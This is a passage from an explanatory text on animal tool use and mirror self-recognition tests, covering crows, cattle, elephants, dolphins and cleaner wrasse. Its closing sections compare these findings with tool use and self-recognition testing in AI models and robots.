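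- The user is responsible for the tool's "proper and effective orientation".

A rat that presses a lever for food is not using a tool, because the lever is fixed in place and the rat does not orient it. A digger wasp that hammers its burrow with a pebble is using one, apparently by instinct. Crain and colleagues think a definition should leave out learning and understanding, as these conditions do, so that biologists can first identify tool use and then ask how much thought it takes.

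The definition separates some behaviours that look alike. An Egyptian vulture that throws a stone at an egg is using a tool, but a gull that drops its food on a rock to break it is not, because the gull never holds the rock. Lefebvre, Nicolakakis and Boire (2002), in *Tools and brains in birds*, note that people call hammers, anvils and vices tools, but only the hammer counts when an animal uses it. Crain and colleagues compare a sea otter with a wrasse, a kind of fish. The otter often rests a stone on its body and pounds a shell against it, while the wrasse pounds a shell against a rock on the seabed. Only the otter is using a tool, because it picked up its anvil, though the wrasse may lack the body to do the same.

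Researchers disagree about whether a hermit crab's shell is a tool. Shumaker and colleagues count it as one because the crab changes its own condition by moving in. Others reject it because the crab uses the shell all the time. Crain and colleagues also reject it, arguing that a tool must perform some intermediate task, whereas the shell is itself the shelter.

Nest building is usually not classed as tool use, even though the bird picks up twigs, carries them and puts them in position. Dani and Ramsey (2025) explain in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* that tool use involves a user, a tool and a separate target, whereas the bird works on the nest directly with its beak. Shumaker and his co-authors call nest building "construction", which means joining objects into a lasting thing that the builder does not hold or handle as a whole once it is finished. Dani and Ramsey object that this rule puts hunting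 with a rifle in the same category as building a nest, while hunting with a spear or a bow remains tool use.

Michael Hansell and Graeme Ruxton argued in 2008 that nest building cannot be distinguished from tool use. If they are right, biologists separate the two only by convention. A woodpecker finch that shortens a twig to reach an insect and a bird that works a twig into its nest both select material and position it for a purpose. It isn't obvious that the finch needs more intelligence than the nest builder. Yet tool making has attracted far more interest, and in *Nest building, the forgotten behaviour*, Guillette and Healy treat nest building as a related behaviour that has been neglected.

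A definition of tool use set by convention can still be useful for cataloguing behaviour if everyone uses the same one. But Crain and colleagues found no criterion shared by all ten published definitions they compared. They also reviewed 100 publications on tool use and found that fewer than half clearly cited the definition they relied on.

### The tooling account

Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, think the usual definitions of tool use group together behaviours with little in common. They prefer a narrower category, "tooling", which Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed in 2018. An animal is tooling when it deliberately grasps an object and, while holding it, uses it to produce a mechanical effect on a target.

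One idea about tool use is that the body and the object work as one system. A person holding a screwdriver can make a movement that the bare hand cannot, but must also keep the shaft in line with the screw and control what happens at the tip instead of at the fingers. Some evidence for this idea comes from macaques. Certain cells in their brains respond to things the monkey sees near its hand, and also to things near a tool while the monkey is using it.

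The vulture is not tooling because it lets go of the stone. Colbourne and colleagues identified 201 types of tool use in the 2011 catalogue by Shumaker and his co-authors, and only 81 qualified as tooling.

This category is tidier, but it does not separate clever behaviour from simple behaviour either. Tooling excludes aimed throwing, which Colbourne and colleagues describe as one of the most demanding ways to use an object, because the thrower has to plan the whole movement and cannot correct it after letting go. Dani and Ramsey add that the category separates similar acts. A macaw that holds a wedge of wood against a nut to help crack it is tooling, but a squirrel that applies snakeskin to its fur to repel predators is not. They would keep tooling as one of four kinds of tool use:

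| | Works by physical contact | Works by changing the flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps hold of the tool | A crow pulls prey from a crevice with a twig | A gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick |
| The user lets go of the tool | A vulture throws a stone at an egg | A ground squirrel throws material to keep a snake from finding its burrow |

Fragaszy and Mangalam also predict that a tooling task will be harder when the animal has to manage several spatial relations at once, when those relations keep changing, when the tool must be placed precisely, and when the target is something other than the animal's own body.

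### Veronika the cow

Veronika is a 13-year-old Swiss Brown cow who lives as a pet in an Austrian village and scratches herself with sticks, rakes and brushes. In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg published the first experimental study of tool use in cattle. They laid a deck brush on the ground in a random orientation and recorded which end Veronika used and on what part of her body. Osuna-Mascaró told DW in *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026) that Veronika used the bristled end 2.5 times as often as the handle over 70 trials.

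The cow typically used the bristles of a brush on broad, tough areas such as her back, with long, forceful strokes, and the handle on soft areas such as the udder, with slower, gentler pushes. The researchers at first took her use of the handle for a mistake, but mistakes would not have followed this pattern. Scimex's *Can cattle use tools?* reports that among other animals only chimpanzees had convincingly shown this kind of multi-purpose tool use.

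In the same report, Osuna-Mascaró says that using a tool on one's own body is generally considered less complex than using it on something else. A likely reason is that an animal scratching itself can feel where the tool touches and only has to coordinate the tool with its own body. An animal raking in food has to watch how the tool meets a separate object and allow for how that object will move. Veronika's task was still physically awkward, because she had to lift the brush with her tongue and grip it with her teeth.

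The study involved only one animal, so it cannot show how common the ability is among cattle. It is still much better evidence than many reports of tool use. *Evidence of tool use in a seabird* (Fayet, Hansen and Biro, 2019) described two puffins scratching themselves with sticks, one of them on camera. Colbourne and colleagues point out that the video lasts 11 seconds and that the stick touches the bird for less than one second, perhaps by accident as the bird tried to scratch itself with its beak. Repeated trials make an accident very unlikely in Veronika's case.

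Veronika had also practised for years. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that she began with fallen branches and that her owner later gave her sticks and rakes. Most cattle die much younger and have few objects to pick up. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg therefore doubt that she is unusually clever for a cow.

### Are tool users better at physical problems?

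If tool use goes with a better grasp of how objects behave, tool-using species should beat their close relatives at physical problems that are new to both. Irmgard Teschke and colleagues tested this prediction on two pairs of species.

Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos use twigs and cactus spines to get prey out of crevices, while small tree finches, which are closely related and live in the same places, use no tools. In a study published in 2011, the small tree finches did at least as well as the woodpecker finches on most of the physical tasks.

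In *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* (2013), Teschke, Wascher and colleagues compared New Caledonian crows, which make several kinds of tool in the wild, with carrion crows, which make none. In the physical task, a bird chose between two hooked canes. Pulling one brought food along inside its hook, while the food by the other lay outside the hook. To pass, a bird had to choose correctly at least 15 times in 20 consecutive trials, within a limit of 180 trials. Two further tasks measured general learning. In one, the birds learned which colour of lid covered food, then relearned it after the researchers swapped the colours. In the other, they had to open an unfamiliar box.

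| Birds that passed | New Caledonian crows | Carrion crows | Woodpecker finches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right cane | 5 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 12 |
| Relearning the colour | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 15 of 16 |
| Opening the box | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 18 |

(The carrion crow figures include one or two hooded crows, a very close relative.)

The New Caledonian crows did better than the carrion crows with the canes but not on the other tasks. We would expect this if tool use goes with a specific talent for physical problems instead of general cleverness. Teschke and colleagues suggest that the finches showed no such difference because their tool use is much simpler than the New Caledonian crows'.

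That explanation could be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the tasks was physical, and the New Caledonian crows did no better on it than the woodpecker finches, even though the crows use more sophisticated tools. When the researchers rearranged the canes and food in four new ways, none of the five successful crows passed the first variation or the last. Most of the New Caledonian crows had also grown up in the wild, while people had raised the carrion crows by hand. The carrion crows even did worse than the small tree finches, which is surprising because some other members of the crow family that use no tools do very well on physical problems. Fear does not explain the carrion crows' failure, since they approached the canes as readily as the New Caledonian crows did.

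In a larger comparison, Lefebvre and colleagues found that tool-using birds tend to have bigger brains. But this does not show that tool users are better at other physical problems, and brain size is at best an indirect measure of what a bird can do.

### Having an ability and showing it

Rooks do not use tools in the wild, but in 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found that captive rooks readily do. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* summarises their experiments. The rooks used stones, sticks and hooks to get a worm, and modified some of these tools. In another experiment, all four rooks dropped stones into a tube of water until the worm came within reach.

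Bird and Emery accept that, because the rooks had dropped stones in earlier experiments, they may have built on actions that had earned them food. But the rooks could still solve the problems, and watching them in the wild would not have revealed this ability. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin (2025), in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, report that Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo also used a tool spontaneously, getting food out of containers with a hooked stick. They suggest that much of the crow family may share the ability but show it only when their surroundings require it.

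An animal that can easily get food with its beak has little reason to use a stick. Even among woodpecker finches, tool use varies with habitat and food availability. A change in the body can also give an animal a reason to use tools. Kea, which are New Zealand parrots, do not habitually use tools in the wild, but *Self-care tooling innovation in a disabled kea (Nestor notabilis)* describes Bruce, a kea with no upper beak that started using pebbles to preen.

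Practice and example also affect tool use. Some wild New Caledonian crows cut tapered, barbed tools from pandanus leaves. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, captive adults that were skilled with sticks but had never made pandanus tools did not make any when given the leaves. Young wild crows take a year or more to make these tools as well as adults do, and they spend much of that time watching their parents.

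A test that requires a tool can hide an ability that an animal has. Colbourne and colleagues describe two studies in which great apes had to move food through a maze without letting it fall into a trap. Some apes could push the food with their fingers, and others had to use a stick. Among apes new to such tasks, those using their fingers learned to avoid the traps, but only a few of those using sticks did. One explanation is that the stick users had to divide their attention between the stick, the food and the traps, and could not feel the surfaces directly.

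A researcher who tested only with sticks might have concluded that most apes cannot learn to avoid traps. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It may also affect the comparison of crows, because Teschke and colleagues suggest that handling a cane placed an extra burden on carrion crows, which are not used to tools. If so, the carrion crows' failure would reflect their skill with canes much more than their grasp of physical problems.

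### Tool use in AI models

For a language model, "tool use" usually means calling another program. Developers list the available programs in the model's context and describe what each one does and what input it needs. If a user asks for 4,817 × 392, the model can write a request that names the calculator and gives the two numbers. The software around the model runs the calculator and adds the answer, 1,888,264, to the context, and the model continues its reply. Models search the web, edit files and operate websites in the same way.

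A model's use of external programs has much in common with tool use in animals. The program is outside the model, and the model has to decide whether a tool would help and which one to use. Editing a file changes the condition of something else, as Beck's definition requires. A web search only returns information, much as the gorilla's stick does.

But the model only sends a request, and another program does the work. This is closer to pressing a lever than to using a rake, because the model doesn't hold or manipulate anything. It can read the result and try again, but it doesn't make the continuous small corrections that an animal makes while holding a stick. Under the tooling account, a program call does not count as tool use.

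The written descriptions of a model's programs make an even bigger difference. A rook has to discover what a stick is good for by looking at it or trying it out, whereas a model can read what each program is for. Calling the right program therefore partly tests whether the model can follow written instructions, which is not the ability researchers want to test in rooks.

Robots can use tools in the sense that animals do, but robot tool use also needs a careful definition. *Robot tool use* points out that if using any object to achieve a goal counted as tool use, a robot would be using a tool whenever it put food in a refrigerator or stood on the floor.

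A test of AI models comparable to the best animal experiments would give the model unfamiliar programs with meaningless names and no descriptions. Some programs would be useless for the task, and the model would have to find out what each one does by trying it. Some tasks would require altering a tool, and others combining several. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested tool combination by giving seven crows tasks that required up to three different tools in sequence to reach food.

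Some tests from 2025 meet part of this standard. In August, Salesforce researchers released MCP-Universe, in which models work with real software services whose exact behaviour they often do not know beforehand. The best model at the time, GPT-5, completed about 44 percent of the tasks. In October, Toolathlon tested models on long tasks that combined tools from a set of 604, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, completing about 39 percent. These scores are too old to indicate what current models can do. Both tests also described the tools to the models, so a higher score would still not show that a model can work out what an unlabelled tool is for.

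Models can also make tools. Coding models routinely write and run short programs for a specific job, such as renaming a thousand files. But they were trained on enormous numbers of programs written by people, so code is a familiar material to them, as twigs are to a New Caledonian crow.

In 2025 George Gao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced VLMgineer, in which a model that handles both images and text designs physical tools for a robot arm and plans how the arm will use them. The system tests the designs in simulation and refines the best ones. Its tools worked better than existing everyday tools on the same tasks. Part of this success comes from testing many designs, whereas a crow cannot try out dozens before making a tool.

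Skill with software tools is also weak evidence of skill with physical tools. A system with strong language but weak object permanence, like those in the workplace profiles described earlier, could use programs well from their written descriptions and still lose track of a stick that has rolled out of sight.

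## Self-awareness and the mirror test in animals

Most research on self-awareness in animals has relied on the mirror test, also called the mark test. A researcher puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal cannot see it without a mirror, and the animal passes if it uses a mirror to find the mark and touch it. "Self-awareness" covers several abilities, and the test directly examines only one of them, although people often treat the result as proof of whether a species is self-aware.

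### Four kinds of self-awareness

The most basic ability is telling one's own body from the rest of the world. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) asked Asian elephants to step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person, which they could not do while standing on the mat. The elephants stepped off more often than in control trials, where they had no need to. Every animal probably has some of this ability. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) points out that a monkey needs to know whether a branch will carry its weight before landing on it.

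The mirror test examines whether an animal can recognise its own appearance. This is different from controlling its body, which it can do well without knowing what its face looks like.

Some animals may also know something about their own mental states, such as whether they have forgotten a thing they saw. In 2001 Robert Hampton sometimes let two rhesus monkeys decline a memory test and take a less attractive reward instead. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they could not decline, as we would expect if they could tell whether they remembered. Yet rhesus monkeys normally fail the mirror test.

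People also have a sense of themselves in the past and future, which depends on episodic memory. Scrub jays provide the best animal evidence for something like episodic memory, but in a 2020 mirror test, California scrub jays showed no sign of recognising themselves. An animal can therefore do well on a test of one kind of self-awareness and badly on a test of another.

### How the mark test works

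The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first mark test in 1970. According to *Simian Selves*, he gave four wild-born chimpanzees a full-length mirror each for 10 days. He described the experiment in more detail in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and made threats, as they would with another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from their teeth and make faces.

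Gallup thought the chimpanzees recognised themselves but worried that his impressions would not convince other people. So he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not feel or smell it.

When the chimpanzees had recovered, Gallup counted how often they touched the marks with no mirror present. Then he brought the mirror back, and they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. Several then looked at or smelled their fingers. Gallup also marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, so the first group had probably learned to recognise themselves during their 10 days with the mirror.

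Macaques of three species showed no sign of recognizing themselves, even after 21 days with a mirror. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still failed the test.

In 1994 Cecilia Heyes proposed a simpler explanation for the chimpanzees' success. Animals touch their faces more as an anaesthetic wears off, so the chimpanzees might have touched the marks by accident at about the time the mirror returned. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, reply that chimpanzees touch the marks most when the mirror first appears and then lose interest, whereas touching caused by recovery from an anaesthetic would rise gradually. They also touch the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. Some researchers have obtained the same result without an anaesthetic. These replies are convincing, at least for chimpanzees.

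Many later studies add a sham mark, which feels like the real mark but is invisible. If an animal responds only to the visible mark, it is probably not responding to how the mark feels.

### Which mammals and birds have passed

Even chimpanzees often fail the mark test. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) cites a study in which Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested 92 chimpanzees. Only 21 clearly used the mirror to explore their own bodies, and only half of those passed.

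In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror almost 2.5 metres tall. Keepers painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other. One elephant, Happy, touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. Every touch was on or near the white cross rather than the invisible one. The other two elephants ignored both crosses, and Happy ignored them in all her later tests.

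Dolphins cannot touch a mark on their bodies, so researchers have to judge whether the animals are looking at it in the mirror. Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported in 2001 that two dolphins looked at their marks. In Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, Gallup suggests that the dolphins were trying to see marks on what they took to be another dolphin. Other critics objected that it is hard to tell when a twisting dolphin is inspecting itself.

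In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) designed a test that addresses both objections. They drew a ring of yellow dye around one of a dolphin's eyes and a ring of transparent dye around the other, then measured which eye the dolphin turned to the mirror. Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror with a yellow ring than with two transparent ones. The fourth did not use the mirror but repeatedly turned its yellow-ringed eye towards the water surface, which also reflects. For two of the dolphins, the researchers could also check for interest in yellow rings on a companion, and they found none.

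The magpie evidence is weaker. Prior and colleagues put a coloured mark on the throats of five magpies. In control trials, they used a black mark, which hardly showed against the birds' black feathers, or replaced the mirror with a dull plate. Two of the birds, Gerti and Goldie, touched the marked area significantly more when the mark was coloured and the mirror was present. They stopped once they had removed the mark.

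Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez put stickers on the throats of nine jackdaws (*Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, 2014). The birds touched and removed the stickers about as often in front of cardboard as in front of a mirror, perhaps because they could feel the stickers. In 2020 Soler and other researchers closely repeated the magpie experiment with more birds. During the mark test, these magpies directed more behaviour at their own bodies in front of cardboard than in front of the mirror.

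Touch does not easily explain the original result, because Gerti and Goldie almost never touched a coloured mark without the mirror. But two birds are not much evidence for a whole species. The birds in the 2020 study were wild-caught adults, whereas the original magpies were hand-raised, so the different results may reflect a real difference between the two groups. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lists negative results for several other birds, including ravens, carrion crows and great tits.

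In May 2026 belugas joined the species reported to have passed the mirror test. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed videos from 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two rarely approached the mirror. The other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, rolled over and bit their own bubbles in front of it, so the researchers marked them. Natasha passed one of the 13 tests that the researchers could analyse, and Maris passed none of her 15.

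In the test Natasha passed, trainers had drawn the mark behind her right ear. She turned that area towards the mirror for 85 percent of her time at the mirror, up from 35 percent before she had the mark. Mildener and colleagues note that chimpanzees can lose interest in marks after their first test, but this would not explain why Natasha failed twice and then passed. In the ten tests after she passed, she never went to the mirror while she had a mark, so these count as failures but provide almost no evidence about whether she could recognise herself.

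### The cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, so it has good reason to notice coloured spots. In the first mark test on the species, published in 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected brown gel under the throat skin of four fish. Three of them scraped their throats against a surface after seeing themselves in a mirror. Fish with transparent gel or without a mirror did not. *If a fish can pass the mark test* points out that a wrasse normally bites parasites off other fish. A wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should have bitten the mirror.

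De Waal was not persuaded. The injection probably irritated the fish. The transparent gel showed that irritation alone was not enough, but a fish might have needed it to connect the spot in the mirror with its own throat. Rhesus macaques similarly ignore a purely visual mark but use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads. De Waal concluded that the fish were closer to monkeys than to apes. He also noted that many fish scrape themselves without any mirror, so scraping is less distinctive than a chimpanzee reaching for its eyebrow.

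Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues responded with more controls in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). They tested 14 new fish, and all 14 scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror. The fish did not do this when the mark was blue or green, or when they saw another fish with a brown mark. These results make irritation a less likely explanation, but it could still have contributed to the scraping when the mark also looked like a parasite.

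Experiments with photographs address that possibility more directly. In the 2023 study *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all 10 fish passed the mark test. As *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* recounts, the fish attacked photographs of both themselves and strangers before they had seen a mirror. After passing the mark test, they attacked their own photographs less than those of strangers. The researchers also showed eight fish their own photographs with a parasite-like spot added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats, although they had no mark to feel.

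All these fish had spent days with a mirror before they passed. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered one the next morning. Seven first attacked their reflections. All nine later approached and turned away from the mirror while watching it, apparently checking whether the image moved with them.

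Six fish scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the quickest after about 30 minutes. One more did so later. The six fish typically began scraping about 10 minutes after their last checking movement, with a maximum delay of about 55 minutes. (The paper gives the minimum as 15 seconds in one place and two minutes in another.)

Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association would have taken longer, so the fish must already have had a sense of self. They infer that self-awareness is at least as old as the bony fishes, which appeared about 450 million years ago. The speed is evidence against long training. The fish also did not scrape while they were still attacking the reflection as a rival, which supports the argument. But a fish may need only a sense of its own body to connect a spot in a mirror with a spot on its throat. The 2025 experiment also had no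 comparison group with transparent marks and relied on the earlier studies for that control.

The table compares some of these results. What counts as a pass depends on what the animal's body allows it to do.

| Animals | Took the mark test | Passed | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that explored their bodies in a mirror | 21 | About half | Touching the mark |
| Asian elephants | 3 | 1 | Touching the mark with the trunk |
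| Magpies, 2008 (not replicated in 2020) | 5 | 2 | Touching the marked area with the beak or foot |
| Dolphins, 2022 | 4 | 3 with the mirror, 1 with the water surface | Spending longer looking when visibly marked |
| Belugas | 2 | 1 | Turning the marked area to the mirror |
| Cleaner wrasse, 2022 | 14 | 14 | Scraping the throat |
| Cleaner wrasse, 2023 | 10 | 10 | Scraping the throat |
| Cleaner wrasse, 2025 | 9 | 7 | Scraping the throat |

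The wrasse passed the mirror test at a higher rate than the chimpanzees, but that is a poor reason to conclude that they are more self-aware. A wrasse has more reason to respond to the mark, because it looks like a parasite, whereas a chimpanzee soon finds that a patch of dye is harmless.

### Why an animal that recognises itself might fail

Some animals may not care about the mark. Elephants cover themselves with dust and mud, so Plotnik and colleagues suggest that a little paint may be trivial to them. Researchers can test for this by adding a mark that the animal can see without a mirror. When Susan Suarez and Gallup did so in 1981, gorillas touched the marks on their wrists but not those on their faces, so they were interested in marks but did not use the mirror to find them.

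Gorillas might also fail because they avoid eye contact, including with their own reflections. Researchers have tried angled mirrors, which prevent an animal from meeting its own gaze, but the two gorillas in one such experiment still failed. Murray, Anderson and Gallup's *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2022) reviewed 15 mark tests, eight of which reported a response to the mark. Studies with better methods were no more likely to find evidence of recognition. Avoiding eye contact may explain some failures, but probably not all the mixed results.

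A mirror is also a poor test for an animal that identifies others mainly by smell. Alexandra Horowitz tested dogs in 2017 with samples of their own urine, some with an unfamiliar odour added. De Waal reports that dogs paid more attention to the altered samples than to their ordinary urine or the new odour alone. This is a reasonable counterpart to the mark test, but a dog might investigate a change in any familiar smell without thinking of the smell as its own.

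Human children provide the clearest example of why failing the mirror test doesn't prove a lack of self-awareness. In the studies that Gallup and colleagues review, some children pass at around 18 months and most do by age two. But when Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, only two touched or removed the mark. The other 80 very likely had a sense of self but may not have known how they were supposed to react to a mark that a stranger had put on them.

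### Why an animal might pass without recognising itself

Training can lead an animal to respond to a mark on its body without recognising itself in the mirror. In 1981 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at marks on their bodies and to use a mirror to find marks in their surroundings. The pigeons then pecked at marks on themselves that they could see only in a mirror. According to de Waal, later researchers could not replicate this result, although *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* describes another study in which pigeons trained with food rewards responded to marks on their bodies.

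Gallup and colleagues compare training pigeons to pass the mark test with teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They argue that pigeons that really recognised themselves should also have used the mirror in ways nobody had taught them, such as to preen, and that these pigeons did not. This is a good reason to consider an animal's other behaviour at the mirror along with the mark test.

Macaques are a harder case. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues rewarded rhesus monkeys for touching the spot where an irritating laser beam hit their faces while they watched in a mirror. After long training, most of the monkeys touched painted marks they could not feel. They also began using mirrors, without being trained to, to inspect parts of their bodies they could not normally see. By Gallup's standard, this behavior is evidence of self-recognition.

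De Waal objects that the trained monkeys touched marks wherever they saw them, including on walls and on other monkeys. His objection weakens the mark test result but does not explain the self-inspection. The training may have taught the monkeys how the mirror related to their bodies rather than just a trick. If so, they had the capacity to learn self-recognition even when they would have failed an ordinary mirror test.

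### Using a mirror to find other things

An animal can understand something about mirrors without recognising itself. Bradford's *Crabs can't hide from an octopus with a mirror* (Science News, June 2026) reports that octopuses can work out where an item is from its reflection alone. To do this, an octopus must connect the reflection with a place in the tank, but it doesn't have to recognise itself, just as a driver can watch traffic in a rear-view mirror without looking at their own face.

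Monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find hidden food but still fail the mark test. African grey parrots and New Caledonian crows have also found food with mirrors, though according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, some birds in such experiments may have seen the food directly with their peripheral vision.

Sogawa and colleagues propose that animals which use mirrors as tools have probably already recognised themselves. In their experiment, the wrasse began to explore the mirror's properties only after they had scraped their throats. Three of them dropped pieces of shrimp beside the mirror and watched the reflections fall. But other species may not follow the same order, and an animal could use a mirror to find a crab without knowing its own appearance.

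### What a pass might show

Gallup and his colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from the mirror test, arguing that an animal must already have a concept of itself to know whose reflection it is seeing. In their view, such an animal can think about its own experiences and use them to work out what others know, want or feel. Gallup therefore expects animals that fail the test to lack empathy and deliberate deception.

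His evidence comes mainly from humans. Children begin to show signs of understanding what others see and feel around the time they start to recognise themselves. In one study, toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to help or comfort their mothers when the mothers pretended to be upset. Some people with schizophrenia have difficulty both recognising themselves and inferring what others think.

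But many abilities appear in a child's second year, and two that appear together need not depend on each other. The clinical evidence is also mixed. Gallup and colleagues report that as many as 30 percent of autistic children may not recognise themselves in mirrors. That means most do, even though autistic children on average have more difficulty than other children inferring what others are thinking.

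Povinelli, a former student of Gallup's, thinks passing requires much less. As Nautilus explains his view, a chimpanzee only has to notice that the body in the mirror looks and moves like its own. When it raises an arm, it feels the movement and sees the image do the same. If it then sees a spot on the image's eyebrow, it can infer that its own eyebrow may have a spot too. The chimpanzee needs a good sense of where its body is and what its body is doing, but it does not have to think about its own thoughts.

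Povinelli's account explains the standard mark test at least as well as Gallup's and requires fewer assumptions. Gallup can fairly reply that a sense of one's own body is already a kind of self-awareness, but that doesn't support his further claims about empathy or knowing other minds. The wrasse experiments suggest that matching movements is not always the whole explanation. A photograph does not move, so a fish that treats its own photograph differently from photographs of other fish must remember something about its own appearance, though this doesn't show that it is aware of its own mind.

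De Waal argues that self-awareness develops layer by layer, like an onion, and is not simply present or absent. He places animals at different levels according to how they respond to mirrors. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window, while cats and dogs learn to ignore theirs. Some monkeys use mirrors to find things, and apes spontaneously use them to inspect themselves.

Capuchin monkeys are Frans de Waal's best example of an animal between recognizing itself in a mirror and mistaking its reflection for a stranger. They fail the mark test, but in one experiment, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey. They were also afraid of strangers but not of their reflections. The difference appeared the first time they saw a mirror, so they had not learned it during the experiment. Gallup and colleagues maintain that monkeys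 still see their reflections as other monkeys. They may be right, but the capuchins would then have to see the reflection as a very unusual monkey.

De Waal's view fits this evidence better than a pass/fail division between species. However, his levels still rank animals on a single scale, with humans and other great apes at the top, largely because of how they behave with mirrors. A dog that knows its own smell well but ignores its reflection has no obvious place on that scale. De Waal calls for a larger set of tests, including some that do not depend on vision. The results might be better described as a set of separate abilities for each species than as a single ranking.

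### How much one result should change our minds

An invented example shows how much a pass or a failure should count as evidence. Suppose we test 200 animals, 100 self-aware and 100 not. Half of the self-aware animals pass, and the other half fail because they do not notice the mark or do not care about it. A tenth of the animals that are not self-aware pass for some other reason.

| Illustrative numbers | Pass | Fail | Total |
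|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aware | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not self-aware | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All animals | 60 | 140 | 200 |

In a hypothetical group of 200 animals, 100 are self-aware, so each animal has a 50 percent chance of being self-aware before the mirror test. Of the 60 that pass, 50 are self-aware, so a pass raises the chance to 83 percent. Of the 140 that fail, 50 are self-aware, so a failure lowers the chance only to 36 percent. With these numbers, a pass is fairly good evidence of self-awareness, but a failure is weak evidence against it.

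The answer also depends on how likely self-awareness seemed before the test. If only 20 of the 200 animals were self-aware, 10 of them would pass, along with 18 of the other 180. A pass would raise the chance that an animal is self-aware from 10 percent to only 36 percent. This is one reason scientists who doubt that fish are self-aware ask for more evidence from a wrasse than from a bonobo, although it doesn't show whether their initial doubts are reasonable.

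The definition of self-awareness matters just as much. If it means the ability to connect a reflection with one's own body, few animals that lack it should pass. If it means the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts, many more animals that lack it might pass. If 30 of the 100 animals without self-awareness passed, instead of 10, a pass would raise the chance that an animal is self-aware from 50 percent to 63 percent. A pass can therefore be good evidence for Povinelli's bodily interpretation but poor evidence for Gallup's introspective one.

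Repeated testing also raises the chance of an accidental pass. An animal with a 10 percent chance of passing any one test by accident would have a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, and a 75 percent chance of passing at least one of 13. We do not know the real rate for belugas, but Natasha's single pass is weaker evidence than it would have been if she had taken only one test.

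Despite these problems, a pass-or-fail test is useful because researchers can set the standard before they see the results, which makes it harder for them to interpret any interest in a mirror as recognition. The test can also help answer the narrow question of whether the mirror guided an animal's touch. If the animal touches a mark far more often with a mirror than without one, and controls rule out other causes, that is good evidence that it did.

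Animals that fail the mirror test include those that attack their reflection, those that use it to find food, and those that never look at it. Gallup acknowledged in 1977 that his method could detect self-recognition but not measure its degree, and that this might explain the apparent gap between apes and monkeys. Mirror tests for robots and language models have the same limitation.

A small change to the mirror test can reveal a partial ability to recognise oneself, as it did in Clark's nutcrackers. These birds store less food when another nutcracker is watching, since the other bird might steal it. In 2016 Dawson Clary and Debbie Kelly found that they also stored less in front of an ordinary mirror, as if they saw another bird, but not in front of a blurry one. In the mark test, most of the nutcrackers made more movements towards the mark with the blurry mirror than with the clear one.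 Clary and Kelly concluded that the birds recognised themselves more easily when the reflection looked less like a rival.

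## Tests of self-recognition and self-knowledge in machines

Engineers can design a robot to pass the mark test, which nobody does with an animal. They can give the robot a model of its own body, a rule for spotting mirrors and an instruction to touch any patch of unexpected colour. The robot will then touch the mark much as a chimpanzee does, but its success is evidence of the engineers' skill, as Deep Blue's success at chess was.

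Language models have no body to mark, and they train on text that includes accounts of Gallup's experiment and people's descriptions of their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can learn from such text to act as if it could introspect, whether or not it can. Asking a model if it is self-aware is therefore almost useless, and researchers need tests that it cannot pass by repeating what it has read.

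### Robots in front of mirrors

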